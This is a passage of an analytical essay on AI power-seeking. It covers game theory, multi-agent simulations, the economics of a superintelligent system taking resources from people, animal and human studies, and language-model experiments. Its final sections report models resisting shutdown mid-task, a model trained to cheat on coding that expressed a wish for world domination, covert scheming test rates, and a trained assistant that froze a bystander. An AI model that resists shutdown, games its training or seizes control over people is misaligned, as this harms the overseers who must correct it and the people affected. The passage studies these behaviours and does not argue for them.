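But all of this assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed. Few dealings between people, or between people and machines, are like that. Both sides can end up worse off after a war or better off after a trade. The person in Russell's example may even want the coffee. Some contests are close to constant-sum, such as two parties competing for a fixed number of votes, a positional good. The theorem describes what happens in such contests, but it gives no reason to expect an AI system to be in one with us.

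### When everyone wants the same thing

In games at the other extreme, all players get the same payoff. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Each gets 2 if they both go to the north café, 1 if they both go to the south café, and nothing if they miss each other. When both go north, each has a power of 2, and neither has it at the other's expense.

Stavrianos suspected that when players have identical rewards, their powers add up to the total of each player's best-case power. This assumes that the players coordinate well. If both friends go to the south café, neither would gain anything by going north alone, so each has a power of only 1 and the outcome is also an equilibrium. Sharing a goal removes the friends' reason to compete, but each still depends on the other, and either can ruin the meeting by staying at home.

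This kind of dependence can give an agent a reason to limit other agents' power even if they all want the same thing. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) imagined agents that can work separately or form an assembly line. The line produces more, but it stops if any agent fails. They measured one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's reward by acting against it for a single step.

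In one of Li and Dennis's small games, a player can choose a risky option that earns 3, or nothing if the other player attacks. A safe option earns 2 either way. The other player therefore has a power of 3 over someone who takes the risky option and none over someone who plays safe. Li and Dennis penalize the player by this power times a weight λ. The risky option is then worth at most 3 − 3λ, so the player should choose the safe option, which is still worth 2, if λ is above 1/3.

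They also proved that a penalty of this kind has the same effect as a chance that another agent will turn against the player. In this game, if the chance of an attack is 1/3, the risky option earns 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as the safe one. So a player might reasonably want protection from a partner with the same goal, if the partner could break down or fall under an attacker's control. This is much like the robot's reason for propping up the branch. The player doesn't need power over its partner to be safe, because it can choose the safe option, which still leaves the partner able to earn 3.

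Li and Dennis had to build this caution into their agents. In a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*, agents trained only to do well at the task left each other with more power than agents trained with the penalty or with occasional simulated attacks. So an agent may have a reason to limit other agents' power but not learn to act on it, especially if its partners have always been reliable in training.

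### Two agents on a grid

Agents can also have unrelated goals, a case between complete opposition and complete agreement. This is perhaps the most relevant case for AI, since an agent that wants coffee or theorems isn't opposed to people from the start. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and an earlier post used simulations to study it.

The experiment used two agents, representing a human and an AI, on a three-by-three grid. The researchers first worked out the human's best strategy for each of many randomly drawn goals, with the AI moving at random. They then froze those strategies and worked out the AI's best response to each one, on the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their strategies would barely change by comparison. They then calculated both agents' POWER for each of the 81 combinations of positions on the grid.

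When the two agents had identical goals, their POWERs were identical for every combination of positions. The human benefited from the AI's options as well as from its own. The human's POWER was 0.914 when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner, and slightly higher, 0.921, when their positions were reversed. The AI had learned to respond to the human, but the human had never learned to respond to the AI, so the human did better when the AI, the more adaptable agent, had more options.

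When the agents' goals were statistically independent, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner, while the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. Harris and Suo called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

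Harris and Suo also tested agents whose goals were identical some of the time and independent the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to zero when their goals were identical about one time in five. This figure depends on the grid and on how the goals were mixed, so it isn't an estimate of how closely a real AI system's goals would need to match ours.

Independent goals led to conflict, even though the agents could pass through each other, because of how Harris and Suo assigned the rewards. Each combination of positions had its own random reward for each agent, so whenever the AI moved, the human faced a different set of rewards. The goals were independent in the sense that knowing one would not help anyone guess the other, but each agent's reward still depended on where the other was.

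The correlation of −0.5 applies to agents that care about the same features of the world, such as the temperature of a room they share. If each agent had cared only about its own position, neither one's POWER would have depended on where the other was, and the correlation over the 81 combinations would have been zero. So the result doesn't show that any two agents with unrelated goals will compete.

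Freezing the human's strategy probably also made the conflict worse. The human had learned to act in a world where the AI moved at random, and it could not adjust when the AI began to pursue its own goals. Real people would notice and respond, unless the AI were as much faster than them as Harris and Suo assumed.

Harris and Suo next moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, keeping their goals independent, and tested what happened when the agents could no longer occupy the same cell. The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked:

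| | Correlation when agents can overlap | Correlation when agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, blocking reduced the conflict slightly. Two agents side by side restrict each other's movements, so both had a reason to keep apart. Blocking gave far-sighted agents more cause for conflict. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and the AI was close enough to trap the human there. The human's POWER was low in the same positions.

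The AI in the maze has no goal of dominating anyone, but trapping the human is useful for many of its goals. This is probably because its rewards depend on where both agents are, so it can control more of what determines them if the human can't move. An AI whose rewards depended only on its own position would gain much less from trapping the human, though it might still benefit from keeping the human out of its way.

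As Harris and Suo made the agents more far-sighted, they noticed that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly, somewhere above γ = 0.9. They presented this as an informal observation and described their results overall as examples rather than a systematic study. If the pattern holds more widely, tests on systems that plan only a few steps ahead could miss reasons to seek control that appear when the same systems plan further ahead.

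### Helping one person at another's expense

Harris and Suo calculated the best strategies for agents that pursue their own goals. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead trained an assistant to increase a person's control over their surroundings. Their experiments show learned behaviour, so they are also relevant to Thorstad's distinction between having a reason to do something and acting on it.

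The assistant's aim was to increase one simulated person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much that person's actions affect where they will be some steps later. Someone locked in a room with the key has more empowerment than someone locked in without it. Researchers like this aim because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Earlier studies had mostly tested it with one person, so Yang and colleagues added a bystander whom the assistant had no instructions to help or harm.

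Yang and colleagues called their set of simulated worlds Disempower-Grid. In each one, the user and the bystander get separate rewards for reaching a goal, sometimes after collecting a key. They can share the goal square, so neither has to lose for the other to win. The researchers first trained the two simulated people alongside an assistant that acted at random, then froze the people's strategies and trained the assistant.

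In one layout, the user started trapped behind a box. The assistant learned to push the box to the right, which freed the user but blocked the hallway the bystander needed. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way and leaving the box alone. It didn't pull the box back, because its objective didn't include the bystander's control.

The assistant harmed the bystander in other versions too. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but reduced the bystander's control about as much as before. It also reduced the bystander's control when it had no body and could move any box. In another version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander in place for four steps, and it did this more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues got similar results with four different measures of the user's control or choice.

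To test whether this depended on where the goals were, Yang and colleagues generated 110 variations of the first layout with the key and goals in different places. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not push the box there. The harm also occurred when the user and the bystander had different goals, so it didn't come from a conflict between their goals.

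Freezing someone is a clear case of power over them, but the assistant learned to do it without having any goal about the bystander or trying to gain power for itself. The user and the bystander cannot pass through each other, so a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the user's way. To the assistant, the bystander and the box are both things whose position affects how freely the user can move.

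One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the empowerment of both people. This increased the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost control, and made no significant difference in the others. The bystander also got more reward, but the user got significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. In the original layout, both people were still better off than with an assistant that acted at random. The remedy may be harder to use in a crowd, because the assistant would have to know what each person can do.

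Yang and colleagues designed their layouts to make this problem possible. They note that it needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can use at a time, and doesn't occur in every layout. The figure of 106 out of 110 therefore measures how reliably the problem occurred in one kind of building, not how often assistants would harm bystanders in general. Bottlenecks are common in the real world, though. An assistant that books every free appointment at a clinic so that its user can choose among them would create the same problem.

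### Trade instead of control

Neither set of simulations let the simulated people learn from the AI's actions and change their behaviour. Real people can refuse to work, move away, retaliate or offer a deal. The coffee robot might pay the person 0.02 to leave it alone. If the person kept the agreement, the robot could expect 0.98, more than the 0.95 it expects if it takes no precaution. But pressing the button is worth 0.99, so the robot would press it. It would choose the deal only if pressing the button were worth less than 0.98.

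The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, worked out when an AI system would prefer trade, assuming that it doesn't care about people at all. It needs zinc to make paperclips, people own the zinc, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Suppose buying is worth 3 to the system, stealing is worth 5 if nobody punishes it, and stealing is worth −2 if people do. If theft costs people 4 and punishing it costs them 2, they will punish it, so the system buys the zinc. If punishing it costs them 6, they won't, so the system steals. (The figures here are only illustrative, since Thompson's model is algebraic.)

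Thompson then supposed that the system is too strong for anyone to punish. If people can move to an area that a rival system controls, stealing everything would drive them away, so a patient system takes little enough that they stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient system still has a reason to leave them something, because people who expect to lose everything will produce less. Thompson compared such a system to a ruler who taxes his subjects instead of taking everything, because he wants them to remain productive.

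For example, suppose the system can either steal 10 units of zinc this year and only 2 in each later year, or tax and take 6 every year. If it values each year's zinc half as much as the previous year's, both plans are worth 12. If it values the future more than that, it prefers to tax. Thompson expected an advanced AI system to be very patient, since people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan.

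This may be too optimistic. A system that expects people to replace it soon has less reason to care about next year's zinc, even if it could run for much longer. If it faces a 60% chance of replacement each year and would get nothing afterwards, it values next year's zinc at most 40% as much as this year's, so in the example above it would steal. The ability to replace an AI system protects people if they can use it as a punishment. But if they can't prevent the theft, the expectation of replacement may encourage the system to take what it can first.

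Thompson argued that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the system, that they can't leave, and that the system is impatient. But not all the better outcomes in his model involve cooperation. Once the system is strong enough to tax people without paying them, it never chooses to trade. He noted that the same reasoning applies to slavery, where the system would provide food, health care and education if they made its slaves more productive. His argument shows that a patient system may prefer controlling people to destroying them, but not that it would always do better by trading with them than by controlling them.

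In Thompson's model, a much stronger system trades fairly in one case. Suppose the system has only one opportunity to take zinc. If people have already mined a lot of it, the system will steal it. But if they mine only what they need for themselves and offer to produce more if the system pays first, a patient system will pay, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. This works only if the system can't force people to mine.

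The case for trade also draws on the theory of *comparative advantage*, which explains why someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still pay him to type, because her time is worth more in surgery. Thompson argued that an AI system might similarly leave zinc mining to people and use its computing capacity for harder problems.

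*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that the theory predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions. A stronger party doesn't need to pay people if it can take their resources or force them to produce what it wants. The surgeon pays her secretary partly because she can't make him work for nothing, he can find another job, and she has no better use for the food he eats.

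An AI system might have a better use for the resources that keep people alive. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who makes cat videos and an AI system that could make 500 with the energy the person uses to make one. If the person makes 100 videos a day, the system can get at most 100 by trading, but it could make 50,000 by taking the energy. The system's greater efficiency makes specialisation possible, but it also increases what the system can gain from theft. Even without theft, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people could earn enough to live on. If the system can outbid them for energy and land, they may be unable to afford food even though they are free to trade.

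The same essay accepts that an AI system would trade with people already protected by guarantees. Those guarantees have to come from something other than the trade, such as enforceable property rights or a system that values leaving people alone. The gains from trade can make an agreement worth keeping, but they don't prevent a stronger party from breaking it when taking everything becomes easier than trading.

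## What studies of humans and other animals show

If the desire for power comes only from a social history, it should appear in animals that live in groups but not in those that live alone. LeCun made roughly this prediction when he contrasted chimpanzees and wolves with orangutans. Field biologists have found that the difference between social and solitary animals is less clear-cut.

### Rank and territory

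In the early 1920s the Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe noticed that the hens in a flock peck one another in a stable order. The top hen pecks any of the others without being pecked back, and the bottom hen gives way to them all. Biologists call this order a *dominance hierarchy*. It forms when one animal keeps winning contests against another, until the loser yields without a fight. A hen's rank is its position relative to other hens, so a hen living alone has no rank.

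High rank often brings food and mates. In spotted hyena clans, the top females and their cubs eat first at a kill, and these females raise more young. High-ranking male baboons tend to father more offspring. But high rank also has drawbacks. Laurence Gesquiere and colleagues measured hormones in wild male baboons in Kenya and reported in 2011 that the top male in a group had higher levels of stress hormones than the male just below him.

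Animals that live alone also fight for control, usually of a place. The North American red squirrel gathers conifer cones into a store in autumn and defends it against other squirrels. Males and females each hold their own territory, and no squirrel ranks above the others. In the northern forests, a squirrel without a store is unlikely to live until spring.

Whether this counts as seeking power depends on which part of the behaviour we look at. The cones would give the squirrel the power to survive the winter even if it were the only squirrel in the forest. Driving rivals away gives it a limited kind of power over them, because it takes away one of their options, as the castaway did to his neighbour by closing the gate. But the squirrel doesn't get its rivals to do anything for it, and its store would feed it just as well if they never came near. Territorial defence is therefore good evidence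 that animals compete for control without a hierarchy, but poor evidence of a dominance drive.

We also can't infer what an animal wants from what it gains by a behaviour. Golden-winged sunbirds in East Africa defend patches of flowers when the nectar they save is worth more than the energy they spend chasing intruders. A sunbird doesn't need to work this out, because natural selection can favour birds that get angry at the right times. The ornithologist David Lack found that a robin would threaten a bundle of red feathers in its territory, though the feathers couldn't compete with it for food. Holding territory is useful to robins, but their urge to defend it operates like a final goal, even when defence is useless.

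### Orangutans, wolves and muriquis

Orangutans spend much of their time alone and have no stable group in which to hold a rank, but adult males still compete for dominance. The largest males have wide cheek pads and give long calls that carry far through the forest. John Mitani, who studied orangutans in Borneo in the 1980s, found that lower-ranking males moved away when they heard a higher-ranking one. Males also fight near fertile females. Mitani also saw many forced matings, mostly by smaller males, in which one animal clearly had power over another without any hierarchy to support it.

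Wolves fit LeCun's contrast less well than their reputation suggests. L. David Mech, who watched wild wolves in the Canadian Arctic, argued in 1999 that a typical wild pack is a family led by the parents, in which contests over rank are rare. The picture of wolves fighting to become the alpha came largely from captive packs of unrelated animals. Young wild wolves usually leave to start their own packs, which captive wolves can't do. Rousseau made a similar point about the man who could always walk away to another tree.

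Group life doesn't always produce a hierarchy either. Northern muriquis are Brazilian monkeys that live in groups of dozens. Karen Strier, who has studied them since the 1980s, found that the males seldom fight, have no obvious ranking, and often wait near one another for a chance to mate.

So living in a group is neither necessary nor sufficient for dominance contests among primates. Someone defending the claim about origin could broaden it to require only a history of rivals, whether or not they lived together. Animal studies can't test that version, because every species has evolved among rivals for food, space or mates.

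### Influence over others or freedom from them

Human studies can separate motives that are hard to tell apart in animals, because people can answer questions and choose between carefully designed options. Psychologists commonly distinguish social power, which is control over other people's outcomes, from personal power, which is control over one's own. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* measures the two separately and relates personal power to autonomy. Most positions of authority bring both. A manager can tell others what to do and has fewer people telling her what to do, so knowing that she wanted the job isn't enough to tell which attracted her.

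*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2016) reports nine studies, conducted in Europe, the United States and India, of whether people desire power for influence over others or for autonomy. Some of the studies measured existing differences between people, and others changed what participants experienced. People wanted power more if they experienced it as autonomy, and gaining autonomy satisfied their desire for power. Experiencing power as influence didn't make people want it more, nor did gaining influence satisfy the desire.

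A New York Magazine article, quoted by the Cologne research centre C-SEB, describes an experiment in which participants imagined being offered a promotion with no extra pay. The article suggests that most people would turn it down. Leaving out the pay rise is a sensible way to remove one instrumental reason for wanting power, though people may misjudge how they would respond to a real offer.

Lammers and colleagues concluded that people want power to control their own lives, not other people. If so, much of the human desire for power is a desire for the autonomy it provides. But autonomy in these studies means freedom from other people's influence, which the castaway already had before his neighbour arrived. Wanting power in order to be left alone makes sense only if somebody might interfere. These findings therefore support the claim about circumstances, that the presence of other people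 gives a person reasons to seek power. They don't show whether someone with no social history could acquire the same desire.

In *Power and choice*, Botti, Inesi and colleagues (2011) suggested that people seek power to satisfy a want broader than freedom from others. They proposed that power and choice both give people a sense of personal control, so someone who lacks one will want more of the other. Choosing between ice cream flavours requires no authority over anyone, so if they are right, something unsocial can partly satisfy the desire for power.

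Six experiments tested the idea. The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes one in which participants read about a boss or an employee and imagined being in that role. They then considered buying glasses or ice cream from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. Feeling powerless made people want the larger selection more, and they would go to considerable trouble to get it. In other experiments, people deprived of choice said they wanted a high-power position more. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people were content if they had either power or choice, but distinctly dissatisfied if they had neither. Someone who already had one gained less from getting the other.

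The result fits the idea that people want power as a means to personal control. If they wanted it only for the pleasure of controlling others, a bigger ice cream menu would be an unlikely substitute. But the result doesn't prove the idea, because two things can substitute for each other even if we want both for their own sake. Someone who has just eaten a large piece of cake may want less pie, although neither is a means to the other. These experiments also changed how powerful people felt by asking them to imagine a role, and imagining being subordinate for an afternoon may differ a good deal from being subordinate for years.

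### The need for power, dominance and prestige

The psychologist David McClelland began an older line of research by treating the *need for power* as one of the main human motives. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* describes this motive as a tendency to enjoy influencing others and to dislike being influenced by them. That definition combines the two things that Lammers and colleagues separated, so we can't tell from a high score on the need for power whether someone likes giving orders or dislikes taking them.

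The power motive predicts behaviour. *The benefits of prosocial power motivation in leadership* cites evidence that people with a strong need for power advance further in their careers and are more likely to reach senior management. According to the paper, they get satisfaction from leading, which sounds like a final goal, but they also believe that they help their organisation most by influencing others, which is an instrumental reason to seek power. In other research, people high in the motive kept more money for themselves when they had to share it out. But arousing the motive can make people more generous, depending on the presence of other people, so a desire for influence need not be selfish.

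*Motives relate to cooperation in social dilemmas* proposes a "dysfunctional" form of the power motive, in which people want power over others as a means to feeling superior. Their final goal is rank, which is closer to the glory Hobbes described than to the goals of Russell's coffee robot.

People can also gain rank without controlling anyone by force. Researchers distinguish *dominance*, which is rank won through intimidation and coercion, from *prestige*, which is rank that others grant freely to people whose skill or knowledge they admire. Stalin had dominance, while Stephen Hawking had prestige. LeCun conflated the two when he said that humans desire domination because we crave prestige. A person who craves prestige needs other people's admiration, and intimidation may be a poor way to keep it.

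Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, found that more cynical people had a stronger desire for power. They wanted it more to avoid exploitation than to exploit others, a motive much like Hobbes's diffidence. They scored higher on the motive for dominance, but not for prestige or leadership. A cynic may want to be feared for protection, so even a high dominance score doesn't prove a desire to dominate for its own sake. But Stavrova measured existing attitudes, so the influence could also run the other way, and people who struggle for power may become cynical about their rivals.

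### Paying for power that brings nothing else

An experiment can show that someone wants power for its own sake only if it removes everything else that power could bring. Economists had found that people would give up money to make their own decisions, but *Allure of Power* (2025) points out that they might do so because they value autonomy or have an illusion of control. In most of those experiments, the decision affected the person who made it.

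Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, instead had participants decide how much money two strangers would receive. In each of ten rounds, a participant chose between giving both strangers 2,000 points and giving one of them 3,000 and the other an amount between 110 and 2,410. Her choice did not affect her own payment. The researchers adjusted the amount after each choice to look for the point at which she was indifferent between the two splits.

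Suppose a participant is indifferent between two ways of splitting points between two strangers when the worse-off stranger gets 1,200 points. Gomez-Martinez and Herz then offer her the same two splits for two new strangers and ask what she would pay to make the choice herself instead of leaving it to another participant. She has nothing to gain by choosing, since she likes both splits equally, and because she decides in private, it can't win her any status. If she still pays, the researchers conclude that she values the power itself.

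They recruited 1,800 people online in the United States, Mexico, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland and Portugal, and found a point of indifference for 1,514 of them:

| Choice | Share of participants | Average price, as a share of their endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to keep the decision | 41.4% | 8.2% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 39.8% | 0% |
| Would pay to avoid the decision | 18.8% | 4.7% |

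On average, people would give up 2.5% of their endowment to keep control of the decision. The amount is small, but a desire for money, safety or reputation does not easily explain it. People who would give up more also tended to value equality less, view authoritarian government more favourably, and score higher on *social dominance orientation*, a questionnaire measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups.

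Two other explanations remain possible for some participants. The first part of the experiment may not have found their true point of indifference, which would give them an ordinary reason to make the choice themselves. The researchers used some of the ten rounds to check for consistency, which should reduce this problem. Some participants may also enjoy making decisions of any kind. Asking them to pay for a choice that affected no one else, such as which of two equally good trees to water, would help separate that enjoyment from a desire for influence. The link with social dominance orientation suggests that the desire for influence is at least part of the explanation.

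This result may be consistent with Lammers and colleagues' finding that influence didn't predict the desire for power. If some people like having influence and others would pay to avoid it, an average across everybody could hide both groups. The researchers also asked different questions. Lammers and colleagues studied what makes people want positions of power, while Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested whether people value influence when it brings nothing else. Gomez-Martinez and Herz note that their experiment can't compare the strength of the two kinds of motive.

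Bertrand Russell, in a passage quoted by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, suggested a way to distinguish wanting power as a means from wanting it as an end outside the laboratory. Someone who wants power as a means first has some other aim, such as passing a law, and seeks office to achieve it. Someone who wants power as an end picks whatever aim is most likely to win office. A politician who changes her programme whenever the polls change is therefore better evidence that people want power as an end than one who campaigns hard for the same law all her life.

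None of this research can test the claim about origin directly, because everyone in these studies grew up among other people, as did their ancestors. The research does suggest that even in a highly social species, much of the desire for power is instrumental, and that the desire for influence as an end in itself varies widely from person to person.

### Whether AI development is more like breeding or evolution

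People and animals owe their drives to natural selection, so whether AI acquires similar drives depends largely on how closely its development resembles that process. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between AI developers already exposes their systems to natural selection, which would favour selfish ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development is more like the domestication of animals, an argument Boudry summarised in an essay for Human Progress. In their view, human designers choose friendly, cooperative and obedient systems to copy and develop further. Wild animals had no breeder selecting for such traits, so the ones that looked after themselves left more descendants.

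Domestication is a helpful comparison, but it doesn't guarantee docility. Schjelderup-Ebbe discovered the pecking order in domestic hens, whose ancestors people had bred for thousands of years. Breeders change the traits they select for, and a farmer who selects only for egg production may not notice how hens treat each other. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected hens by how well whole families did in shared cages, and deaths fell steeply within a few generations. His results support Boudry and Friederich's view that selection can make animals more peaceful, as long as the breeder measures the right thing. AI developers have an advantage over Muir because they don't have to start with an animal that already competes for rank.

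Boudry would expect a true contest for survival to produce ruthless machines, for example if millions of robots fought for control of a factory and the winners reproduced. He also worries about AI systems going feral, copying themselves outside human control as escaped animals do, and thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI. He and Hendrycks agree about what natural selection would do to AI, but disagree about whether it is happening.

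Boudry's essay also rejects the argument for instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on natural selection. He argues that the word "goal" misleads us into assuming that a machine's goals persist from one situation to the next, as an evolved animal's do. A chess program tries to win its current game, but it doesn't resist if someone unplugs it one move from checkmate. He would give AI systems only conditional goals, which apply while they are running and are always subject to further instructions. He might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero.

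For the coffee robot, such a rule would work much like the threat of retaliation. If the person has a 5% chance of switching the robot off, the designers need only a slightly better than 4% chance of detecting resistance to deter it, so even quite careless supervision would be enough. But if the person has a 50% chance, the designers need an almost 50% chance of detecting resistance. The rule also depends on the robot wanting the reward its designers wrote down.

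Boudry quotes a joke by the psychologist Steven Pinker that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found no difference between men and women in the desire for power for its own sake, but their experiment tested choices about how to pay two strangers, which is very different from conquest. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still want to survive and won't let others tamper with their goals. These are two of the drives that Omohundro predicted, and neither requires a wish to conquer.

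### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers the evolutionary objection as Zador, LeCun and Pinker put it. He points out that the case for AI power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence, not on the claim that machines will seek power because humans do, so evidence about animals such as hens and hyenas doesn't affect it.

He gives a similar answer to people who object that most humans aren't very power-hungry. Most of us have roughly the same abilities as our neighbours, have limited time, and live under laws and moral rules that we take seriously. The downsides of seeking great power would usually outweigh the benefits for us. They might be much smaller for an AI system in different circumstances, so we can't infer from ordinary human restraint that the system would show any.

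Carlsmith also notes that some training methods resemble evolution, particularly those in which many agents learn by competing. OpenAI once trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the doors, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them.

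The hiders had no direct use for the ramps and took them only to limit what the seekers could do. This is a form of power over others, and the hiders learned it without being rewarded for rank or submission. A supporter of the claim about origin could reply that the hiders had a social history of a sort, since they had played against seekers throughout training. That seems right, but it means engineers can supply the relevant history in a simulation without intending to produce power-seeking.

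Carlsmith thinks a better version of the evolutionary objection is that natural selection was never aimed at stopping animals from seeking power, whereas AI developers can train against it, perhaps fairly easily. A system could learn not to consider plans that involve gaining power in ways its designers didn't intend. He accepts that this is possible but calls it "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring useful plans that it understood the world well enough to find. Also, developers can penalise only the power-seeking they observe.

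Training may also fail in a way that resembles evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but most people care about food, friends and children rather than their genes as such. Training that selects for performance may likewise produce a system that wants something else that went along with performing well. Carlsmith mentions power as one possibility. If gaining resources regularly helped a system do well in training, it might come to want resources for their own sake, much as robins came to defend their territory even against feathers. The system would then have a final desire for power to do things, which it could have acquired in a simulated world with no other agents.

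## Tests of language models

LeCun expects machines to lack a dominance drive because they have no social past, and Russell's coffee robot has no goals about people. Language models don't fit either description well. A language model has never lived in a hierarchy, but it first learns to predict text written by people who have, including gossip, political memoirs and science fiction about machines that rebel. Its developers then train it further, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

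This training could give a model people's regard as a final goal, which would make it a social agent. But a model can earn reward by pleasing people without having that as a goal, just as people can spread their genes without wanting to. We can only find out which goals a model has by looking at how it behaves.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found strong theoretical arguments that some AI systems would seek power, but no public example of a system that had done so against its designers' intentions. Some language models had written in tests that they would be willing to gain resources or power, but Hadshar pointed out that they might have done so only because their training text contained similar statements.

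### Imitation and means-end reasoning

A model could act as if it wanted power by imitating people who want it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If the assistant resembles a person who is afraid of dying or likes being in charge, the model may act that way, even if its developers never rewarded it for doing so.

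Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why training Claude, Anthropic's model, to cheat on coding tasks also led it to express a desire for world domination. They propose that cheating suggests a malicious character, and that the model adopted the character's other traits too. Nobody hardwired the desire, which LeCun thought would be necessary. The training was about code, and the model had already learned about villains' ambitions from the text it was first trained on. This result concerns only what the model said, and a model can talk about ruling the world without doing anything to bring it about.

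In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI to test how it affected their behaviour. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The experiment is good evidence that models learn behaviour from descriptions of AI, but the score covers misaligned behaviour in general rather than power-seeking in particular, and the models were small by current standards.

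A model could also reach the same behaviour by *means-end reasoning*. It has a task, notices that something will stop it, and acts to prevent that, as the coffee robot does. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for covert misbehaviour, adding an explicit long-term goal to the instructions sharply raised the rate of such misbehaviour, to between 74% and 81% in four models.

We might tell the two explanations apart by changing the details of a scenario. Suppose a model is copying a company's files to a new server, reads that technicians will switch it off before it finishes, and resists. We could change the facts so that another program will complete the copying, or change only the wording so that the technicians talk about "killing" the model instead of "closing the session". A model that reasons only from means to ends should stop resisting in the first case and ignore the new wording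 in the second. A model that imitates a frightened character might still resist in the first case and should react strongly to the word "killing".

Real models may both imitate people and reason about how to reach goals, since people reason this way too and a model can learn it from them. A model might therefore reason its way to resisting shutdown because the character it is playing would. The test is still useful because it shows whether the behaviour depends more on what the model would achieve or on how the situation is described to it.

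### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The simplest experiments give a model a task and no rivals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command each time to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

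The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. When they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all other instructions, the rate fell to 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the original instructions had been ambiguous, because the user had asked for the answers to the maths problems and the model could not give them if it shut down. The team ran a similar experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied immediately in 7% of trials when it had no advance warning, and in 84% when the user had told it to allow a shutdown. It complied in all of 1,000 trials when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The same instructions worked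 every time with o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. Telling the models that the team would wipe them and replace them with a newer model made no difference.

In another control, the team kept the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished the maths. All three models complied every time. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist. The results largely match LeCun's 2019 claim that a robot would no longer have an interest in its survival once it had delivered the coffee.

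The shutdown experiments are therefore decent evidence that models can resist interruption in order to complete a task, but poor evidence that they want to survive for its own sake. Palisade's researchers largely agree. One wrote that the resistance came in large part from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade had never claimed otherwise. The DeepMind team also accepted that models might have a mild preference for survival, but thought this experiment was too sensitive to its instructions to measure one.

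People still disagree about how reassuring this is. If a model's reasons to resist shutdown come entirely from the task we give it, we can add an instruction to allow shutdown and expect the model to obey it. That is an advantage over an agent with its own desire to survive. But an instruction covers only the behaviour somebody thought to mention. If a model worked out afresh in every session that staying on or getting more computing capacity would help with its task, it would seek those things regularly, even if it never wanted them for their own sake.

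Thorstad argues that Palisade's results don't show that future systems would resist shutdown when about to cause a catastrophe. Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems, the study used only one task, most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from Grok 4, and the DeepMind team eliminated resistance in the models they tested. These are good reasons for caution about predicting catastrophe, but they matter less to whether resistance requires a social motive, because even one model that resists shutdown in order to finish its maths problems is enough to show that it doesn't.

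The models had no rivals in these experiments, but the setting was still social because a user had set the task and somebody had arranged the shutdown. A useful follow-up would replace the shutdown script with a failing battery that was about to stop the work. If models protected the battery as readily as they avoided the script, we would have better evidence that they treat a person's decision as one more obstacle.

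### Competing for energy

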